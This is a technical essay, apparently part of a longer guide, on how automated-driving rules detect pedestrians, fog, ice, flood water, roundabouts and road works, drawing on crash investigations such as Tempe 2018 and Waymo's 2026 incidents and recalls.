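At night, the errors are mostly missed pedestrians. The share of detections that were real people barely changed for Mahin and colleagues' YOLO11m, from 75% on clear days to 74% at night. *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for mobile robots, reports the same pattern from a manual check of 300 frames. Lowering the confidence threshold after dark may therefore be worth the extra false alarms for a rule that only reduces speed.

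Detection also depends on who the pedestrian is and how they stand. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. In an older simulation study, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), detectors also did poorly on child-sized figures. The gap disappeared close to the car, but that helps little when a rule has to start at 40 metres.

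In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, detectors missed people more often when they were seen from the side or had their legs together. Most people crossing the road are seen from the side, and many people waiting on the kerb have their legs together. Hiding the legs also hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body, and a parked car hides the legs first.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates people hidden by objects from people hidden by other pedestrians. The distinction is useful here because a rule needs only one detection to start. If a detector misses one member of a group at a crossing, someone else in the group will probably trigger the rule, but if it misses a child alone behind a van, there is no one else to trigger it.

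Adding a second type of sensor only partly solves the problem. In the tests for *RADE-Net* (2026), fog, rain and snow badly degraded laser sensing and affected radar less. But radar detected pedestrians poorly, partly because they reflect little of its signal.

### Counting encounters instead of frames

None of these tests measures the share of encounters in which the event never occurs or occurs too late, which is the number a rule's author needs most. Two detectors can have the same score even if one detects every pedestrian but misses them in every tenth frame, while the other misses every tenth pedestrian completely.

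To measure how reliably the detector triggers the event, an engineer can collect recorded approaches to crossings with a pedestrian present, run the whole chain from detector to event, and count how often the event occurs before the 40-metre mark. About 300 independent encounters with no failures would support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Night, rain and partly hidden pedestrians each need their own count, because a low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in one of these conditions.

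Frame scores can also make perception look worse than it is. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) score each error by its consequences. They calculate how hard the car would have to brake for a missed object and how much speed it would lose because of a phantom one, then combine the scores over each object's track. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They recommend using the scores to find failures worth studying, but not as a substitute for testing the complete system.

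No such count is available during a trip, and the messages to the planner don't show that a pedestrian was missed. *TRIM* (2026) calls this a silent failure and looks for signs of it in the detector's internal activity over several frames. It is a preliminary study of a warning signal that takes little compute, and it does not present the signal as a safety mechanism on its own.

### Tempe, 2018: a person who never became a pedestrian

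On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport crashes, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | System's prediction or action |
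|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between moving along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around it |
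| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore could not detect that the pedestrian was walking steadily across the road, and instead predicted the motion of a typical vehicle or bicycle in that lane. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

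Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system held back its braking for that second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, and the car travelled about 19 metres. By then the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

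Software was only part of the cause. The operator had been looking down at her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the software's limits permit even when braking can only lessen the impact.

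A rule triggered by "pedestrian detected" would never have started in Tempe, however short its confirmation window. Step 3 should therefore count hits for the tracked object, whatever its current label. The trigger could then be "person, cyclist or unidentified object moving towards the car's path", which needs only a position and a direction.

The delay was also a kind of confirmation window, but it began when the danger was already urgent. A rule that reduces speed early has time for half a second of checking, and it leaves less speed for emergency braking to remove.

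### Triggers that fire before anyone is visible

A confirmation window doesn't help when a child comes into view a second before the car arrives. A rule can instead fire at places and times where people are likely to appear: a crossing on the map, a row of parked cars, or a street near a school at drop-off time. Such triggers depend more on maps and clocks than on pedestrian detection. They will usually fire when no child is about to run out, and the rule's designers have to accept that. A stopped school bus is a similar warning, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a federal query into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around stopped school buses.

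At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The child got out of the fifth car and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. SMDP's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports the police's preliminary view that the child had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard.

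Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's model of a fully attentive human driver in the same situation predicts an impact at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, the car reacted faster than a person would have.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. Waymo's comparison doesn't settle whether the car was cautious enough, because it concerns the response once the child appeared, not the speed at which a careful driver would have approached. The NTSB's report is preliminary, and neither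 agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

The car would have stopped before reaching the child if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17, assuming the child appeared at the same distance and the car braked equally hard. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes slightly more road than stopping from 15 mph.

The street next to the crash site had a 15 mph school zone, but it ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. A rule that used the end of the zone as its exit event would have lifted the cap less than two seconds before the collision. Children also cross beyond the end of the zone, so the exit should lie well past it, at least during drop-off and pick-up.

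A parked-car trigger might have failed as well. NHTSA says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. Software that looks for parked cars could easily classify that queue as ordinary traffic. "Stationary vehicles that could hide a person" is a better trigger because it covers both accounts. Combined with the school and the time of day, it would add little delay, since driving 200 metres at 15 mph instead of 25 takes about 12 seconds longer.

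## Detecting rain, fog, ice and flood water

Rain, fog and grip vary by degree, unlike the presence of a pedestrian at a crossing, so the difficulty is choosing which quantity to measure and at what value a rule should start. These conditions tend to last for minutes or hours, so a car usually has more time to detect them than it has for a child who runs out from behind an SUV. Flood water leaves less time, because a car can come upon it in seconds and has to stop before the water's edge.

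### Short sight and low grip

Fog, spray and heavy rain shorten the distance at which a car can detect an obstacle. Water, snow and ice reduce tyre grip, so the car needs more road to stop. Either effect can occur alone, since fog can lie over a dry road and black ice, a thin transparent layer that is hard to see, can form on a clear night. These cases call for different changes to the plan, but a single "bad weather" rule would treat them alike.

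Engineers describe grip with a friction coefficient, μ, which is the largest force the tyres can exert on a level road divided by the car's weight. To stop a car of mass *m* from speed *v*, the brakes must remove its kinetic energy, ½*mv*². At full grip the braking force is μ*mg*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s², and over a distance *d* it removes μ*mgd* of energy. The mass cancels out, which leaves

*d* = *v*² / (2μ*g*).

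At 40 mph (64 km/h, or 17.9 m/s) this gives:

| Typical surface | μ | Braking distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 23 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.4 | 41 m |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 82 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 163 m |

The actual friction coefficient, μ, depends on the tyres, the temperature and the depth of water. The braking deceleration of 5 m/s² assumed for the wet road at the crossing corresponds to a μ of about 0.5.

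Because μ is in the denominator, the same error adds far more to the braking distance on a slippery road. If the software estimates 0.7 and the true value is 0.6, the car needs 4 metres more than expected to stop. If it estimates 0.2 and the true value is 0.1, the car needs about 80 metres more.

### The speed at which a car can stop within what it sees

Suppose a car detects a stationary obstacle at a distance *S*, and its brakes take effect after a delay *t*. It travels *vt* during the delay and then needs its braking distance, so at the highest safe speed

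*vt* + *v*² / (2μ*g*) = *S*.

Solving this quadratic equation for *v* gives

*v* = √((μ*gt*)² + 2μ*gS*) − μ*gt*.

With a delay of half a second, the limits are:

| Distance at which the car detects an obstacle | μ = 0.7 | μ = 0.4 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 122 km/h | 94 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 65 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 25 m | 55 km/h | 44 km/h | 24 km/h |

These speeds leave no margin, so a rule should set its caps lower. *S* also has to be the distance at which the car's own perception reliably detects something like a person in dark clothes, which may differ from the visibility a weather station reports.

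The software should measure visibility and grip separately but calculate the speed cap from both. Separate caps for fog and wet roads can be unsafe when the two conditions coincide, even if the car follows the lower cap. For example, a fog rule written for dry roads might allow 55 km/h when the car can see 25 metres, while a wet-road rule written for 100 metres of visibility allows 94 km/h. In fog on a wet road, the car would then drive at 55 km/h and need about 37 metres to stop, 12 more than it can see. In μDrive, an active rule blocks later ones from changing the same setting, so the cap would stay at 94 km/h if the road became wet before the fog arrived.

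Other actions are needed for only one of the two effects. Low grip limits speed in bends even when the view is perfect. On a level bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car starts to slide at 67 km/h if μ is 0.7 and at 25 km/h if it is 0.1. Low grip also calls for gentle steering and braking, which fog on a dry road does not. A fog rule that limited braking to 2 m/s² would prevent the car from braking as hard as it needs to when an obstacle appears late.

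### What can sense each state

No single source covers all these states. The times in this table are typical orders of magnitude:

| Source | What it detects | How fast | What it confuses or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain sensor | Drops on the windscreen | About a second | Takes spray for rain, and misses a road that is still wet after the rain |
| Camera | Rain, fog, a wet or white road | A fraction of a second | Takes glare or a dirty lens for fog, and black ice for a wet road |
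| Lidar (laser ranging) | Light that drops or fog scatter back | About 0.1 seconds per scan | Takes dust, exhaust or spray for fog, and gets few returns from smooth water |
| Wheel slip | Tyres losing grip | A fraction of a second | Takes gravel or a bump for ice, and gives no warning before the car is on the ice |
| Road weather station | Temperature and moisture of the road at one spot | Every few minutes | Misses ice on the next bridge |
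| Forecasts and warnings | Likely rain, frost or flooding in an area | Minutes to days ahead | Miss small, sudden storms, and cover many roads that stay safe |

*What's in the forecast* (2022) describes how Waymo has used its cars as weather stations. The cars combine data from cameras, radar and lidar with detections of raindrops on the sensors' windows. Engineers compared these data with readings from dedicated visibility sensors to derive a measure of visibility around the car. The software uses this measure to tell fog from rain and to estimate how heavy either is.

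The post also gives good reasons not to rely on public weather stations. One station near San Francisco stands on a mountain at 3,553 feet, while most clouds in the area lie between 1,500 and 2,500 feet, so it can't observe the fog below it. Many others are at airports, where the weather may differ from the weather a few miles away. Waymo says its cars detected drizzle that the local weather radar missed. The post is the company's description of its own system from four years ago. It gives no error rates, and the number it describes measures visibility, not grip.

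Grip is harder to measure in advance. A car that slows at 2 m/s² without slipping has shown only that the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.2, which is true of both packed snow and dry asphalt. To learn more, it would have to brake much harder, and the result would apply only to the road it had just covered. An ice rule should therefore trigger when ice is likely, such as when the road surface is moist and near freezing, or when the car is approaching a bridge on a cold night, since bridges also lose heat from below. Wheel slip can then confirm the ice, and the car can warn those behind it.

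The car needs to detect flood water and measure its depth. A camera mounted 2 metres above the road views water 50 metres away at an angle of just over 2 degrees to the surface. At that angle, smooth water acts much like a mirror, so the camera records mostly sky and buildings, and most of the laser light reflects away from the car. If the map includes road heights, software could estimate the depth from the position of the water's edge. For example, if the edge is 40 centimetres higher than the lowest point of the road, the water is about 40 centimetres deep at that point. The estimate would be wrong if the flood had washed part of the road away.

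### Turning a measurement into an event

An engineer can use the braking formula to set the threshold. At 40 mph on a wet road with a μ of 0.4, a car needs 50 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. The engineer might therefore report "short sight started" when the detection distance falls below 60 metres, to leave some margin. The same fog would need no rule on a slower road, so "fog detected" is a poor trigger if the software has the detection distance.

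Visibility also fluctuates. Suppose successive readings, ten seconds apart, are 75, 58, 63, 57, 66, 82, 84, 85 and 86 metres. A rule that applies whenever visibility is below 60 metres would start twice within half a minute. If the rule instead ends only after visibility has stayed above 80 metres for 30 seconds, it starts once, at 58 metres, and ends at the last reading. Waiting a few seconds to confirm a low reading does little harm when fog thickens slowly. But at 40 mph a car covers 54 metres in three seconds, so it could enter a fog bank before the rule starts.

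For grip, classes are more practical than a single threshold:

| Estimated μ | Value to use for the speed cap | Braking distance at 40 mph with that value |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0.5 | 33 m |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 54 m |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 109 m |
| Below 0.15 | None: end the trip | |

The boundaries are only examples, but the classes should be narrower at the slippery end, where small differences in μ change the braking distance most. Setting each cap from the lowest μ in its class keeps it safe for every road in that class. There should also be an "unknown" class, with its own cautious cap, so that a sensor failure is not treated as a dry road.

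### Vision-language models as weather sensors

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text. An engineer could make it look for hail or standing water by changing the instruction, without training a new detector for each condition. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models recognise operating conditions without training for the task.

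The researchers collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 concepts. Twelve of the concepts are weather conditions, and the rest include signs, road markings, scenery and problems such as illegible signs. Each image has one label, for its most prominent concept, and they measured recall by how often the model's answer included that concept. The test could not measure false alarms, because an image labelled "fog" might well contain other, unlabelled concepts.

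GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. It was 0.40 with one long list of concepts, 0.59 when the researchers divided the list among five "experts", including one for weather, and 0.73 with detailed reasoning steps. The weather expert had to look for visible precipitation or poor visibility, identify the main cause, judge its intensity and distinguish types of ice by size and shape. These instructions took more than 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per image, and the model had to process each image five times, which would be difficult to do several times a second in a car.

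One attempt to simplify the task had the model first identify the type of road and then consider only the concepts that fitted it. Recall fell sharply, to 0.22, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second. A flood detector that looked for water only after another module had reported rain would have the same weakness, and would miss flooding from a burst water main on a dry day.

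With the best instructions, four models scored as follows:

| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The weather scores are based on only 120 images, so each has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the order of the top three models may be due to chance. Even the best model missed nearly a quarter of the weather images. The researchers chose images that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight, and detection would be harder for a car driving at night in the rain. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

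To measure false alarms, Ünal and colleagues used a second set of street images with labelled objects such as signs and road markings. Gemini found 98% of the objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, with 18% wrong. These figures don't cover weather, but they show that a model with higher recall can also raise more false alarms. The researchers conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to be used alone as an on-board sensor. They recommend using these models for work that people can check, such as auditing a route before cars drive it.

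### San Antonio: the car detected the flood and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially untraversable water and "proceeded at reduced speed". Claims Journal (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into a creek. Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in flood water in the city about two weeks earlier, according to a local news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*.

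On 20 April, the car detected the flood water but responded wrongly. The recall report defines the same defect, in which the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The report gives no cause. Perhaps the designers did not want a car to stop on a fast road, with traffic behind it, for what might be a shallow puddle. But slowing down does not make deep water passable, so when the software detects water that may be too deep, the car should stay out of it until there is evidence that it is shallow.

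From outside the car, late detection could look similar to a software decision to continue. At 40 mph (64 km/h) with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car that detects water 30 metres ahead still enters it at about 45 km/h, even under full braking. An investigator would need the detection distance from the car's log to rule out late detection. The recall report does not include that distance, but its wording suggests that the car continued because of a software decision.

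Waymo restricted its service on the same day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy used weather-related operating limits and map changes to keep cars from driving where and when there was a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, but it did not change how a car responds to water.

In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one. Later that month Waymo was still working on software updates, and it is unclear whether a final remedy has followed. The outcome of another 2026 recall, which concerned freeway construction zones, is better documented because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the software changes Waymo made.

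### Atlanta: the storm came before the warning

The interim remedy soon failed. On 20 May 2026, more than two inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to the local newspaper AJC (2026). An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, and Waymo had to recover it.

The San Antonio area had two flash flood warnings on the day of the incident, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An operating limit triggered by such warnings could have kept the car off that road. In Atlanta, the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any alert, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that Waymo's other internal triggers had not taken effect either. The fleet's weather rule failed to trigger, and the car's own response did not make up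 for it.

A rule that ends a trip because of flooding must also check whether the stopping place is flooded. One passenger told AJC (2026) that her taxi first got stuck while trying to pull over into a flooded church car park.

### San Francisco, November 2026: stopping in the wrong place

On 18 November 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped for flood water, but some blocked traffic. At about 10:20 a.m., one stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car blocked one of the only passable lanes. The person who filmed it wrote that this lane was the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Across the city, a passenger reported spending an hour and a half in a Waymo car that pulled over about ten times.

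The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, reports in *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) that another car broke down or got stuck at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Shortly after 11 a.m., Waymo announced in its app that it had paused the service. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that the pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its operations before stopping them completely. The service stayed suspended for the rest of the day.

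These stops show that "stop before the water" is an incomplete rule, though they do not establish that Waymo had fixed the defect from April, which concerned faster roads. The car should also take an earlier turn if it can, and otherwise stop where other vehicles can get past. If several ordinary cars ahead drive through and the water stays well below the middle of their wheels, the lane is probably passable, at least for now.

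The following week, Waymo acted earlier, pausing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of forecasts of heavy storms and exceptionally high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). According to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026), the mayor said the pause would last indefinitely.

### Rules in the car and limits on the fleet

A rule in the car can respond to water on one street, whatever caused it. A fleet-wide limit can keep cars away before any of them reaches the water, but only if someone or something predicts the flood. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather warning would cover, and got no answer.

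| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Cost in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the car | Water on any street, including from a burst main | Water that the car fails to recognise or detects too late | Delayed trips and blocked lanes |
| Closing flood-prone roads on the map when heavy rain is likely | Known low-lying roads | Floods in new places | Detours, and some addresses that cars cannot reach |
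| Pausing the service in a whole city | Every flooded street, if the pause starts in time | Sudden storms and floods without rain | Every trip in the city |

The number of trips lost to a pause does not depend on how much flooding there is. If 500 cars in a city each make 20 trips a day, a one-day pause cancels 10,000 trips, whether two streets flood or two hundred. Waymo paused service repeatedly in 2026. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes the interruptions in May. They included pauses in Dallas and Houston, which Quartz (2026) reported were precautions based on forecasts. The Washington Times (2026) reported a suspension of several weeks in San Antonio, the company's longest until then.

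An earlier trigger prevents more incidents but needlessly cancels more trips. Forecasts triggered the pause of 23 November. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes another pause, on 25 December 2025, triggered by an official flash flood warning. On 18 November 2026, cars were already stuck when the full pause began.

The cars' own detections could help identify flooded streets that a forecast misses. The fog map that Waymo described in 2022 already combined observations from many cars. Similarly, software could close a street to the whole fleet as soon as one car detected water there, and pause the service if, say, three cars detected water in different streets within ten minutes. The first car to reach a flooded street would still depend on its own rule.

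A storm also causes trouble for many cars at once. The passenger whose car kept pulling over in San Francisco could no longer reach support and suspected that too many people were calling. If each car must stop and ask a person whether the water is passable, the remote staff may be unable to keep up during a storm. Limiting the number of cars in service during heavy rain would reduce the load on staff without stopping every trip.

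A fleet-wide limit also needs an exit event. In its app on 18 November, Waymo told passengers, "We'll be back when road conditions improve and the forecast is clear." These two conditions can be met hours apart, because water may remain in an underpass long after the rain stops. A limit that ended when the weather warning expired could therefore send cars back into the flood. It would be safer to reopen roads in stages, starting with high ground, and to keep each flood-prone road closed until a person or sensor at the site confirms that it is clear.

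## Detecting roundabouts, junctions and road works

Rules about road layout draw on both maps and cameras, and whoever writes a rule has to decide how far to trust each. A roundabout stays in place for decades, so a car can get its location from a map long before the cameras detect it. But a freeway lane that was open an hour ago may now be blocked by cones that the map may not show yet.

### Events from the map and events from the road

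A high-definition map stores the positions of lane edges, stop lines and signs to within centimetres. The car estimates its own position by matching sensor readings to features in the map, a process called *localisation*. Software can then measure the distance along the route to the next roundabout and report an event when it drops below 100 metres. This works at night, around a bend and behind a lorry, as long as the estimated position is right and the road has not changed since it was mapped.

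Both assumptions can fail. *RTMap* (2025), a system that builds maps from repeated drives, treats precise localisation and detecting changes such as construction zones as equally necessary for using a stored map. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem.

A position error shifts every event that comes from the map. If the car is 5 metres farther along the road than it estimates, it starts slowing for the roundabout 5 metres late, which hardly matters. But it then stops with its front 5 metres past the yield line, so the car should detect the painted line for the final stop instead of relying on the map. A sideways error of 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, could make the software apply a closure to the wrong lane.

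Signs, markings and cones show the road as it is now, but other vehicles can hide them. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of real and simulated highway work zones. In half of the simulated scenarios, a vehicle directly ahead hides signs and barriers. Road-work signs and the colours of temporary lane markings differ between countries, so the simulation covers six national or regional standards.

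The LEDs in electronic signs flash too fast for people to notice, but a camera can record a frame in which part of the message is dark. In *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles*, Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues (2026) got a clear image of only three of the seven message boards they encountered. They also note that maps often lack temporary speed limits, so a car that cannot read the board may have no other source for the limit.

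### When the map and the sensors disagree

| Map | Sensors | Possible explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout ahead | No sign or ring detected | A lorry hides it, or the map is old | Slow down as for a roundabout |
| No roundabout | Yield sign and ring detected | New road layout | Yield, and report the change |
| Lane open | Cones across the lane | Road works began after the last update | Stay out of the lane |
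| Lane closed | No cones detected | Work has ended or not yet begun, or the car missed the cones | Use another lane or route if possible |

In each case, one source is enough to start a rule that restricts the car. The rule should end only when neither source supports it or the car has passed the place.

Software can also combine the two sources as probabilities. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring, 2026) cites earlier work that combined information from the web with sightings of cones and signs in this way. Suppose a car is 20 times as likely to detect a cone on a stretch with a closure as on one without. If closures affect one stretch in a thousand, detecting a cone raises the probability of a closure to only 2%. If a published schedule already puts the probability at 50%, detecting a cone raises it to 95%.

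Detecting no cones is also evidence about whether a lane is closed, but it is weaker than it seems. If the schedule makes a closure 80% likely and the car would detect cones at 90% of real closures, the probability of a closure is still about 29% when it detects none. That is far too high for the car to enter the lane at full speed.

### A roundabout in four phases

A car has different duties before, at and inside a roundabout, so one rule cannot cover them all:

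| Phase | Trigger | Requirement | Exit event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | The yield line is less than 100 metres ahead | Stay slow enough to stop before the line | The car crosses the line |
| Entry | The line is less than 5 metres ahead | Wait behind the line until there is a gap | The car crosses the line |
| Circulation | The car crosses the line | Keep to the lane, and do not stop to let others in | The car leaves the ring |
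| Exit | The car passes the last exit before its own | Signal, and yield to people crossing the exit road | The car has passed that crossing |

The table is easy to misapply to a car that takes the first exit. The car never passes an earlier exit, so its exit phase has to start as soon as it enters the roundabout.

If the software reports "entering roundabout" when the car crosses the line, a single rule to yield to traffic on that event cannot replace the first two rows, because the car has already failed to yield. A car that crosses at 30 km/h and then brakes at 5 m/s² stops about 8 metres past the line, in the path of the traffic it should have let through. From 50 km/h, it stops after about 21 metres. Both distances allow for the tenth of a second that a μDrive speed command takes.

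Bozga and Sifakis (2021), in *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, place the duty where it belongs. They model a roundabout as a ring of road segments on which entrances and exits alternate, and they turn two sentences from a driving guide into logic. In the notation used for the crossing rule, their formulas are:

```
G( at_entrance -> (at_entrance U gap) )
G( (at_entrance & gap) -> F in_roundabout )
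```

Here `gap` means that no vehicle in the roundabout will reach the car's position within a set distance. The first formula requires a car at the entrance to stay there until there is a gap. The second requires a car at the entrance to enter eventually when there is a gap, but sets no deadline.

An engineer has to choose the distance. If the car has to travel 10 metres to join the roundabout and accelerates from a standstill at 2 m/s², joining takes 3.2 seconds. In that time, a vehicle already in the roundabout covers 26 metres at 30 km/h and 35 metres at 40 km/h, so a gap set in seconds would suit varying speeds better than one set in metres.

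Several details of the model need changing before software can monitor real traffic with it:

- The model includes every vehicle's route, so a vehicle that will leave before reaching the entrance does not count. A real car can't know this, and should assume that others will stay in the ring until they visibly turn off.
- An entrance is a single point, and software checks positions at separate moments. At 30 km/h a car moves 0.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so it could drive past without the software ever finding it at the entrance. The last few metres before the line should count as the entrance.
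- `U` requires the gap to appear at some point. If a recording ends while the car is still waiting correctly, the formula counts as violated.

The formulas also don't require the car to slow down beforehand. For stop signs, Bozga and Sifakis add a requirement that the remaining distance must never be shorter than the safe braking distance. The same requirement would work for a yield line. With gentle braking at 2 m/s² and half a second of delay, a car at 50 km/h has to start slowing about 55 metres before the line, so a trigger at 100 metres allows for late detection.

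### Junctions where the order of arrival matters

At a junction where every road has a stop sign, vehicles take turns, and the car has to track which one arrived first. Bozga and Sifakis record how long each vehicle has been stationary and let the one that has waited longest go first. If two have waited equally long, the one on the right has priority.

The waiting time depends on tracking. If the perception system loses a waiting vehicle behind a van and then registers it as new, that vehicle's waiting time restarts at zero and the automated car may go out of turn. Two measured times will almost never be exactly equal, so the priority rule for ties needs a tolerance of perhaps half a second.

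Some formalisations leave the hardest judgement, such as whether a gap is safe, to other software. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) covers the 14 junction rules of the UK Highway Code and builds on an earlier version in simple temporal logic. That version represents "safe gap" by a single symbol, so the formula requires the car to wait for a safe gap but does not define one.

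### How well can cars detect road works?

Xie and colleagues recorded 32 kilometres of driving through and around a German highway work zone by day and night. They then compared detectors trained on general driving data with detectors trained on the work zone itself. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it places them:

| Detector | Sensors | Day: general training | Day: work-zone training | Night: general training | Night: work-zone training |
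|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 55.8 | 79.4 | 48.9 | 81.6 |
| PETR | Cameras | 22.4 | 43.5 | 15.2 | 44.0 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 15.7 | 76.6 | 24.5 | 77.7 |

The general training data came from similar sensors, so differences in hardware probably explain little of the gap. But the work-zone training and test recordings came from the same 6 to 7 kilometres of road works, so some of the advantage may be specific to that site, and a detector trained there could do worse at other road works. Adding simulated scenes to real ones improved all three detectors, but CenterPoint scored only 18.4 by day when trained on simulation alone.

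These scores also cover cars and lorries, and they do not measure whether a rule would start in time. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues come closer to measuring this. Their software classifies the car as outside, approaching, inside or exiting a work zone. It uses hysteresis, so confidence must reach 0.70 for the software to register that the car has entered the zone and fall to 0.45 for it to register that the car has left. In 490 video sequences, it detected 96.5% of the periods inside a work zone, and 68.7% of the periods it reported were real.

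The 96.5% can include very late detections, because any overlap counts, even if the car is almost through the zone. On average, the reported time of entry was 4.7 seconds too early or too late, and a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels about 137 metres in that time. The software was poor at recognising the approach, which is the phase a safety rule needs most. The periods it labelled "approaching" overlapped the true ones by only 11%, compared with 9% for "exiting" and 47% for "inside".

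It also read only 21 of 39 speed-limit signs, though it read at least one sign in nine of ten drives. By design, it never assumes a limit it has not read, so a planner that relied on it alone would keep its normal speed after a missed sign.

In Berlin, Wullrich and colleagues instead set high confidence thresholds because a false detection could make a car brake unnecessarily. Almost every detection was then correct, but the share of objects found fell from about 90% to 75% for barriers and for one type of marker panel. Most of the missed objects were far away and would probably be found later.

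Their software also needs fewer sightings at higher speeds: five at 50 km/h, three at 80 and two at 100. This reduces the delay, but the system tracks objects only within 50 metres. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 100 km/h needs 77 metres to stop, so it would reach the first barrier at about 59 km/h even if it started braking 50 metres away.

### The freeway recall of 2026

In April and May 2026, at least thirteen Waymo cars drove into freeway work zones. The amended recall report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA on 2 July describes two groups of incidents, one of them in Phoenix. There, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into work zones. Road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so a schedule could have warned the cars before they reached the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars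 learned of closures and responded to them.

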